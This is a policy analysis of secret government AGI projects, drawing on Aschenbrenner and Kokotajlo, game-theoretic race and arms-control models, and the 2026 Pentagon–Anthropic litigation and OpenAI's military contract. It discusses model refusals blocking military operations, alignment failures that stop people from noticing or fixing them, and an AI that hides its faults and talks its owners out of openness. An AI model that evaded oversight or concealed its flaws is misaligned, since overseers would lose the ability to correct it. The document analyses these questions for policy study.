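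One reader replied that the same argument would have condemned industrialisation, and that if Google built an AI that served only Google, another company would sell one that served its customers. That is a good answer while several developers are roughly level, but it works less well for a military system far ahead of all others, because nobody could buy an equivalent. A state with such a system might hide it until rivals could no longer stop it, or give them enough influence over the system that they didn't feel conquered.

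In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a theory of deterrence on this fear. (Schmidt had chaired the Defense Innovation Board.) Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that raced to build it would threaten its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so its rivals would try to sabotage the project before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and think it already exists.

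*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments guard model weights like other sensitive information, because terrorists with a copy could use it to engineer a virus or attack a power grid. It also recommends tracking AI chips, which it compares to the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. But it favours some transparency about data centres, presumably because rivals who have to guess what is inside may assume the worst. A government can therefore guard the weights without hiding the project.

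### Forecasts of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, thought the American government would take charge of AGI development whether or not people wanted it to. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred leading researchers working at a secure site. He expected contracts and half-voluntary company mergers rather than outright nationalisation. He argued that no company could protect its weights from Chinese spies, and that a chief executive should not command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also thought competing companies would struggle to slow down near the end of the race, while a single project could use part of its lead to work on safety.

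Aschenbrenner did expect some sharing. A close alliance of democracies would pool resources, as Roosevelt and Churchill had in a secret wartime agreement on the atomic bomb. Everyone else would be offered the peaceful benefits and a promise that the system would not be used to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on how they used AI. The offer did not include a say in how the system should behave. He noted that even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project, and suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials, which would mean that at least some legislators knew it existed.

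In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme for AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, preferred the Apollo moon programme as a model. Each programme cost about 0.4 percent of American output a year, or roughly $100 billion in today's terms. But Apollo was civilian and public, and its technology spread into ordinary industry.

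*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, questions whether military importance leads to government control. If AGI is "intelligence on tap" that thousands of firms combine with their own tools to make different products, a government can keep its weapons secret without running the whole industry. Most military technology works that way. So did the Pentagon's use of AI up to late 2026, when it was still adapting commercial models.

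Governments might also take control informally. In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, Herd (2025) imagined a couple of officials visiting each leading company, asking to follow its progress, and mentioning how unpleasant it would be if Congress or the president got involved. Herd believed that existing laws on military technology would let the government go much further, although he is not a lawyer and relied on chatbots for his list of them. If he is right about the visits, a state could influence a powerful system without setting up a project for Congress to fund, journalists to investigate, or the government to announce.

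Herd was unsure whether government control would be good. Fewer projects would mean fewer chances of an accident or a malicious user, but power would be more concentrated and the race with China might become more hostile. He thought a promise to share the civilian benefits could be believable, since sharing costs little when wealth is growing very fast.

### How often the government has been in charge

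History offers a rough check on these forecasts. One researcher estimated how often the American government had controlled important new technologies, using a list of 27.5 innovations from 1886 to 2023 that included the computer and the first synthetic virus. Control meant the power to take at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the technology. The government had controlled 7.7 of them, or 28 percent. (The fractions come from technologies with several developers.)

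The share of projects under government control was 35 percent during the world wars and the Cold War and 19 percent at other times. It was 38 percent for projects that would cost more than a billion dollars at the scale of today's economy, and 24 percent for cheaper ones. Because advanced AI is expensive, the researcher tried counting each costly project three times, which raised the overall figure to 31 percent. But only three of the eight costly projects on the list were under government control, so reclassifying one would change the 38 percent figure to 25 or 50 percent.

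A critic objected to the classifications. The list treated the aeroplane as free of government control because the Wright brothers invented it privately, though manufacturers later built military aircraft to government orders. By that standard AI is already a private technology, since academics invented neural networks decades ago. The list also treated the human genome as uncontrolled, although the government started and largely funded the project to decode it. The entries varied widely in scope, from nanotechnology to a single experiment on a virus. The researcher defended the figures as approximations, but the objection about timing is serious, because a state can take over a technology long after its invention.

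*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. Participants considered the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, and assumed someone would develop it in the United States by 2035. They gave a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it. For a project to count, the government had to decide when training started and stopped and receive the finished model, so a system it seized afterwards would not qualify.

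| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Several laboratories working together under government direction | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A company nationalised partway through | 4% |
| A company legally compelled to build the system | 3% |

Participants thought there was a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control such a project if there were one. Multiplying the two figures gives about a 16 percent chance that the first such system comes from a military or intelligence project.

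The participants were very uncertain, with an average range of 11 to 61 percent, and a group discussion barely changed anyone's forecast. The organisers' own list of 35 American innovations suggests mostly higher rates than 28 percent: 40 percent for general-purpose technologies, 57 percent for technologies with both civilian and military uses, and 78 percent for very expensive projects. Past AI systems had the lowest rate, at 23 percent. One reason for the higher rates is that the organisers left out technologies developed abroad, which the American government could hardly have controlled.

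None of these figures measures secrecy. The government ran both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and it showed Apollo on television.

### Reasons to stay silent

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) explained why the leaders of an AGI project would keep quiet about it. He guessed that AI companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before the public heard of it, and he expected those leaders to extend the delay. They would fear a public outcry, rivals racing harder to catch up, and domestic opponents who might shut the project down. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared such opponents. AI that does much of the research would also make the secret easier to keep, because the project would need fewer people.

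Kokotajlo expected the project's leaders to tell the White House, even if their motives were bad, because a president who knew nothing about the project might close it when an employee raised the alarm. A president who already supported it would be more likely to call the employee a traitor. But the president couldn't judge whether the AI was safe, and would hesitate to bring in many outside experts because each one might leak. That would leave a few dozen people responsible for checking the AI, and a similarly small group deciding which of their warnings to act on.

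The same small group would also decide what the system should value. Kokotajlo asked whether it should always obey official instructions, or defy them if the people giving them had become corrupt, and whose side it should take if the government and the company came into conflict. Insiders have an obvious reason not to raise these questions with outsiders, who clearly have an interest in the answers.

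Competition between states would strengthen these motives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested that an AI hiding its own faults would also benefit from secrecy, and might persuade its owners to break earlier promises of openness. Nobody can test this for a system that doesn't yet exist, but it is a reason not to rely on the AI's own advice about whom to tell.

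### Reasons to speak

A small team may miss a dangerous alignment failure. Kokotajlo distinguished failures that lead a system to stop people from noticing or fixing them from those that do not, which people can usually correct as they go. One failure of the first kind could be catastrophic in a system with wide access and authority, so somebody has to find it early. He expected hurried, heavily automated development to produce at least a few of these. Outsiders have caught what insiders missed in other secret projects. Matt Blaze found a flaw in the Clipper chip after five cleared cryptographers had studied only its cipher.

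Spying may also make it pointless to keep a project secret from rivals. Kokotajlo pointed out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, and expected China's leaders to learn what an American AGI project was doing whether or not the American public knew. Aschenbrenner instead concluded from Chinese spying that the project needed much tighter security. Both can be right because they were concerned with different information. Aschenbrenner worried most about weights and research methods, which a rival could use at once. Kokotajlo wanted to publish capabilities and arguments about safety, which he thought a rival would mostly know already or gain little from.

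A government could tell its allies about a secret AI project without telling the public, so the need for allies is a weaker reason for openness than it may seem. Aschenbrenner wanted Japan and South Korea in the alliance for their place in the chip supply chain, and Britain because Google DeepMind is there. Their governments would certainly want to know what they were joining, but the wartime agreement he took as his model was also secret.

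Chessen and Martell based their case on legitimacy. Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, so he was not an opponent of military AI. They warned that a secret, militarised project would increase public suspicion and slow the adoption of AI. They cited nuclear power, which they said had caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust, partly because people associated it with weapons. Public trust matters for AI that a government wants its citizens to use. It matters less for a system that plans military campaigns, which citizens wouldn't use, although legislators would still have to fund it.

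Kokotajlo's more basic concern was about legitimacy. Even if the system worked, a tiny group would have unprecedented power and reasons to keep it. They might, for instance, fear standing trial for earlier reckless decisions if they gave up that power, and ask the AI how to avoid a trial. He had once thought the best protection was for good people to build AGI first, but came to think they would be tempted too.

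### A compromise, and the replies

Kokotajlo proposed that the public should know what the latest systems could do and be able to criticise the people making decisions about them, while researchers studied the models themselves. He did not want the weights published. Once a company's AI reached an agreed level, the company would publish its internal models' best scores and give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model it still used internally. It would also publish a safety case, keep it up to date, invite comments and let employees criticise it without permission.

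Kokotajlo thought this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for faults. In this report's terms, the proposal combines disclosure with supervised use and a little consultation. Outsiders could comment, but he conceded that "the same tiny group of biased people" would still make the decisions.

One reader objected that the plan would help competitors. Published scores and access to the models would show rival companies which lines of research worked, help them raise money and let them train imitations on the models' answers. Kokotajlo had argued that foreign spies would know most of this anyway, but American companies probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union once spied on the United States. Another reader answered that investors and industry insiders already knew roughly what was happening, while the public lacked reliable information and could too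 easily dismiss warnings as hype.

The replies also raised the risk of misuse. Researchers looking for hidden faults may need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and companies had not been sharing such versions with academics. It is hard to tell from one conversation whether a person asking about a pathogen is testing the model or planning an attack. Defenders of the plan answered that ten thousand known researchers are far fewer than the general public, and that a company could limit each researcher's use of the model. The critic partly agreed and added that people using AI assistance could read roughly one in a thousand of the conversations.

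That answer is weaker for a military system. A ministry could hardly let ten thousand people question a model trained on secret files, since its answers might reveal what the files contain. It could instead let them test the model before the secret training, then have a smaller group with security clearance check what the training changed.

### What happened to the unreleased models of 2026

Events in 2026 fit part of Kokotajlo's forecast, which was that companies would have a powerful capability that outsiders knew nothing about and that officials would hear of it first. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that they had found with unreleased models. They had already told the American government.

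But the companies then disclosed it themselves, which he had not expected of people in their position. The government's early access to other models wasn't wholly secret either. President Trump's order of June 2026 publicly limited the government's head start over other trusted partners to 30 days, much less than three to nine months. No American project of the kind Aschenbrenner described had become public by December, though his deadline had not passed.

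Still, this evidence can't refute the forecast. Outsiders don't know when either company first had the capability, so they can't measure the delay. Kokotajlo also expected secrecy to be strongest around AI that matches the best people at every intellectual task, and it is unclear from the announcement whether these models do. Both examples come from companies, which gain customers by showing what their models can do, while a ministry's hidden system would produce no such public evidence.

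### Knowing how close a rival is

Openness could also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can improve its chances by cutting precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

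A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for itself, given what the others do.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each such win is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the one race out of *n* that the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so

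*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's skill. The leader no longer has to guess, and drops its precautions just far enough that the second team would not find it worthwhile to overtake. If the gap in skill is Δ, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, that means an 80 percent chance of disaster. The formulas for two teams give these risks:

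| Enmity *e* | Range of skill *μ* | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More information never makes the race safer than complete ignorance, but a state with a finished system at least knows what its own can do. The more useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns, where the result varies. In the bottom row, where the rivals are less hostile and cutting corners matters more, the race is safer if both sides know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can prevent the trust that rivals need for an agreement.

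Some experimental evidence suggests that a team's position in the race affects its caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that when pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. Disclosing a project could therefore make a rival more reckless if the rival learns that it has fallen behind.

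Kokotajlo would answer that rivals are already racing as hard as they can and know enough from their spies. If so, secrecy keeps the public ignorant without changing the danger. The model also covers only disclosures that reveal how far along a team is. A government could publish a behaviour specification without revealing its progress. The model leaves out the possibility that outsiders who find faults in the specification might make the same safety effort more effective.

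### What an inspector also learns

A government may be willing to prove that it is behaving well but still refuse inspections because they would reveal too much. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their own government learns how to win a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem explains why states spend so much on weapons when an agreement could leave both sides better off.

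In their model, one state may arm secretly while another watches. Suppose first that it watches only through its own spies. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a deal can hold if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is what the cheater gains once armed, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

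With *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1, the temptation to cheat is 5. If spies detect 20 percent of attempts, the expected loss from cheating is 2.8, so the deal fails. If inspectors raised detection to 60 percent, the expected loss would be 6.4, enough to deter cheating. But the inspectors might also learn where to aim missiles or whom to recruit for a coup. If that knowledge makes attacking more attractive than keeping the agreement, the deal fails because the inspections reveal too much.

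Coe and Vaynman found this problem in three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq had no banned weapons left to hide, but it blocked the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because they would have exposed its military weakness. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Cold War agreements also mostly covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

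Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applied the argument to AI training. He considered an agreement under which the United States and China would declare very large training runs in advance. A large cluster of chips is easy to notice, but a chatbot company and an intelligence agency may both use it. To check a declaration, inspectors would want to see how the chips are connected and used. They might then learn how quickly the country could put more computers to work in a crisis and which sites serve its armed forces. Better analysis would help inspectors catch cheating, but it would also help them infer more of this sensitive information, so the inspected state might restrict access further. Daley also warned that a leader who expects a lasting monopoly gains nothing from warning a rival in advance.

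The problem is smaller for some disclosures than for others. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman's work on new technologies, stresses whether a state can control what information it gives away and show that it does. It largely can with a behaviour specification, since officials can read every line before releasing it, but they can't be sure with live access to a data centre. Vaynman has since argued that political change at home, such as a new leader, can make monitored agreements possible, so a refusal need not be final.

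### Does outside review pay?

A simple calculation brings several of these arguments together. Let *p* be the chance that the system has a dangerous flaw, and *L* the harm the flaw would do. The project's own staff would detect it with probability *d*<sub>in</sub>, and with help from outsiders the probability rises to *d*<sub>out</sub>. Outsiders also bring a chance *q* of a leak that costs *C*. Asking them is worthwhile if

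*p*(*d*<sub>out</sub> − *d*<sub>in</sub>)*L* > *qC*.

Suppose a secret project's AI has a 20 percent chance of a flaw that would do 100 units of harm. Staff alone would catch the flaw half the time, and outside reviewers would raise that to 80 percent. Consulting them carries a 30 percent chance of a leak that would do 10 units of harm. Outside review would then prevent an expected 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.5) × 100 = 6 units of harm and cause an expected 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the project should ask for it.

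Suppose that 70 of the 100 units of harm would fall on foreigners or later generations, and the state counts only the other 30. The gain from disclosure drops to 1.8 while the loss stays at 3, so the state stays silent. It would need to count at least half the harm to break even. Secrecy can therefore be rational for the state but bad for the world, even when everyone agrees about the risks.

If there is a 60 percent chance that spies have already given rivals whatever the outsiders might leak, the expected loss from leaks falls from 3 to 1.2, and even the state that counts only 30 units should ask outsiders. This is Kokotajlo's argument about Stalin in numerical form. However, finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it. If the state would act on only half of what outsiders found, a gain of 6 would shrink to 3, which is no more than the original expected loss.

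The state could also invite a limited number of experts. Suppose it invites them one at a time, and each has a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw that everyone before has missed but adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a leak. The first expert brings an expected gain of 2 and an expected loss of 0.3. Later experts add the same risk but a smaller gain, because it becomes less likely that a flaw remains. A state that counts all the harm would stop after nine experts, and one that counts only 30 units would stop after four. Kokotajlo's guess that the White House would bring in some experts but "won't bring in many" roughly matches the second state's choice. These numbers may still overstate how much cleared experts would help, because they often have similar training and so tend to miss the same things.

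All the figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The detection rates are the easiest to estimate better, because a ministry could plant known faults in a model and compare how many its staff and outsiders find. The harm is the hardest to estimate, since it depends partly on whose losses the state chooses to count.

### Publishing the alignment work

A government could also reduce the harm from a leak by publishing the parts that give a rival the least advantage. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that states keep their most capable systems secret but release their alignment methods, including the code, training procedures and tests. If the United States published a better way to detect deceptive answers, rivals who adopted it would be less likely to lose control of their AI, which would make Americans safer too. The argument is that the United States would keep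 its lead because alignment methods "don't help you train bigger models".

That is true of only some alignment methods. According to the proposal itself, others also make a model more useful, and it suggests removing the sensitive details from such work or accepting a small loss. Its claim that alignment methods don't help anyone win a war is still too strong, because a hostile commander also wants an AI that follows orders. Tests, monitoring tools and reports of failures are easier to release.

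The proposal also says that state agencies "won't" publish voluntarily. It relies on legislators to compel them, as they did through freedom of information laws and inspectors general, and calls for an independent technical body to decide which work counts as alignment. Legislators would have to act before national security exemptions became entrenched, and the rules would have to cover programmes that most legislators had never heard of.

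## 2026: the Pentagon, its suppliers and the limits on military AI

The American government already has contracts with AI companies, whether or not it ever starts the kind of project Aschenbrenner predicted, and in 2026 it fought publicly over those contracts. The dispute was about whether the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, or the company that built a military model decides what the model may be used for and what it may refuse.

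### New terms for suppliers

On January 9, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, sent senior officials a six-page AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Under the strategy, the department would become an "AI-first" force, with AI agents supporting decisions from campaign planning to the last steps of a strike. Suppliers would have to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

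Under the heading "Responsible AI", Hegseth gave officials 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language stops a supplier from forbidding any use the law permits. He also gave the department's AI office 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a main criterion for buying models. He ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that gets in the way of truthful answers.

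The contract term governs what the military may ask a model to do, while the objectivity test concerns how the model answers. Those answers depend on training, so the department was choosing some of the values its models should have. But Hegseth did not define objectivity. If an officer asked a model to rank ten targets and it added that striking two of them would probably be unlawful, one tester could score the warning as truthful and another as ideological. Whoever writes the benchmark decides which score is right, and Hegseth gave that job to an office inside the department without telling it to consult anyone.

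The department had used "Responsible AI" to mean putting into practice its five ethical principles of 2020, which followed a public consultation. The new strategy left those principles out. But as Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* pointed out, it did not cancel the department's older preference for human control of autonomous weapons, so different commanders might read the rules differently. Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in a department directive, so the board could apparently waive them.

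### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks and the first to build custom models for national security. The fullest public account of what went wrong is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

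Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and a version called Claude Gov since March 2025. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

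That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for each. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons and that a mistake could be grave. That is a technical claim that tests could check and better models might one day make out of date. Anthropic's argument about surveillance was that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law "was not written to address", and a perfectly reliable model would make that worry worse. Citizens should decide how much their government can learn about them, and an AI company has no special authority on that question.

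Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was the department's chief negotiator. He later testified that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a ban. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a contractor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use. Still, an officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike both the call and the uncertainty.

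### The deadline and the designations

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since Claude could hardly be both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

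Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the military up to six months to replace them. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the armed forces could do any business with the company.

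The formal designations came several days later under two laws. The first, passed in 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems, and the second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the designation under each law was separate, and it challenged them in different courts.

Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the designation. The next day, March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

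### What is public about Claude Gov

Anthropic's published constitution covers only the company's general-access models, so it does not determine how Claude Gov, the government version, should behave. Outsiders learned more about Claude Gov from the lawsuit.

Anthropic limits the commercial Claude in three ways: it trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and makes customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has only some of these limits. Its monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores, and it cannot change or switch off a model after handing it over. The two bans on military use therefore relied on written promises, and Anthropic would probably not have known if an officer had broken one.

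The public knows what Anthropic asked the military not to do with Claude, but the court's account gives much less detail about what Claude Gov is trained to refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its requests. The court contrasted that version with the "specially tailored" government one, which suggests that Claude Gov refuses less.

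### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. Her case covered the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

The 2010 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In his four-page memo, the government's entire written justification, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Lin found that the company had no means of doing so, and by then the government had largely stopped arguing that it did. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

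The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly train its moral views into a future model. Lin did not believe that this fear explained the government's actions. The two restrictions had been in place for two years while the department praised Claude and raised Anthropic's security clearance. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and in his memo Michael held the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it. After the designation, officials kept discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and news reports in April said the NSA had begun deploying it. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand.

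The judge rejected one of the company's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and repeated that the department could buy AI from any supplier it chose. The ruling protects a supplier that publicly refuses the military's demands, but it does not require the military to accept the supplier's limits.

### The ruling in Washington

In April, however, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the department obtains AI during a war. The Pentagon reviewed and reaffirmed its decision on June 3, and Anthropic filed a second petition, according to Foretek (2026) in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon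 Designation*.

The appeals court argument in May was largely about unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box". According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas was willing to set aside the heated rhetoric and the fear of a remote "kill switch" because the model would still be unpredictable without them. But every company's models are unpredictable. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, therefore returned to the issue of trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

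On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion, and Rao joined it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the reasoning. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way. The majority thought this was "ample support" for finding a risk that the law covers. On free speech, it held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company favours regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to reply.

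Katsas was most worried that a model would refuse at the wrong moment. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quoted his warning that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause operations to fail. He acknowledged risks on the other side too, but wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she thought the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk did not cover Anthropic. The statute's history gives her reading some support, since Congress wrote these laws with spies and saboteurs in mind, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. But the 2018 definition covers sabotage or manipulation by any person, while the 2010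 definition requires an adversary, which may help explain why two courts disagreed about much the same events.

Lin and Katsas also looked at different dangers. Lin asked whether Anthropic could or would sabotage a model that the military already had. Katsas was concerned about limits that Anthropic trains into a model before delivering it. The department can test for those limits, but no test covers every situation, so Lin's findings don't resolve his concern. His concern doesn't explain, however, why Anthropic was the only company that had to be removed.

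Neither ruling had settled the dispute by December. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the military and its contractors could not use Claude for the department's work.

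### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three "red lines" against using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. OpenAI said that it had asked the department to offer other companies the same terms and that Anthropic did not deserve its label.

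The published extracts of the contract are less absolute than the red lines. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The ban on directing autonomous weapons without a person in charge applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the policy stopped requiring human control, this clause would no longer forbid anything. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. However, the extracts give a date only for the directive on testing such weapons, not for the clause about human control.

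OpenAI relied more on engineering. Its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that the company controls and can update, and engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would help the government use them. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, so a cloud service could not power one. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a connected drone could take its orders from a model in a distant data centre, and the contract and the filters would have to prevent that use.

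These filters make the department's case against Anthropic harder to follow. OpenAI can block a request during an operation. Hegseth's department said it feared Anthropic would do this, but Anthropic had no means of doing so. The department evidently accepted such control from a supplier that had signed the lawful-use clause.

On March 2, after several days of criticism, OpenAI and the department added language to their agreement that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement before using its services.

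Critics were not satisfied. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that he did not believe the contract really excluded the intelligence agencies. He also doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers on citizens from existing databases as "surveillance". (Anthropic partly funds Carson's political group.) A former Pentagon official called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card", because agencies often gather Americans' data while targeting foreigners and do not consider that intentional. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who later supported Anthropic in court, said that only releasing the contract could clear things up. OpenAI had not released it, and its head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, wrote that she did not think she had to share the wording.

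### OpenAI's July principles

On July 8 OpenAI published a five-page set of principles for its work with armed forces, intelligence agencies and police. OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, attempts to evade the law or official oversight, or high-stakes decisions or uses of force without "appropriate human judgment". It will support intelligence work and military operations, including offensive ones. It also allows targeting, but with closer scrutiny of systems that do much of the targeting.

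The July text is looser on weapons than OpenAI's February red line, which was "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. It says that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must decide what kinds of target a weapon may engage, for how long, where and under what constraints, but the weapon could pick its own targets within those bounds. OpenAI maintains that the two positions are consistent. They may be if "direct" means acting with no such bounds, but few readers of the February announcement would have understood it that way.

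| Terms | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | What the supplier can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department's clause, January | Anything lawful | Anything lawful | Nothing, if the use is lawful |
| Anthropic's policy for military users | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance | Object, if it finds out |
| OpenAI's contract, as amended in March | Not where law or policy requires human control | No intentional surveillance, even with bought data | Block requests, or end the contract |
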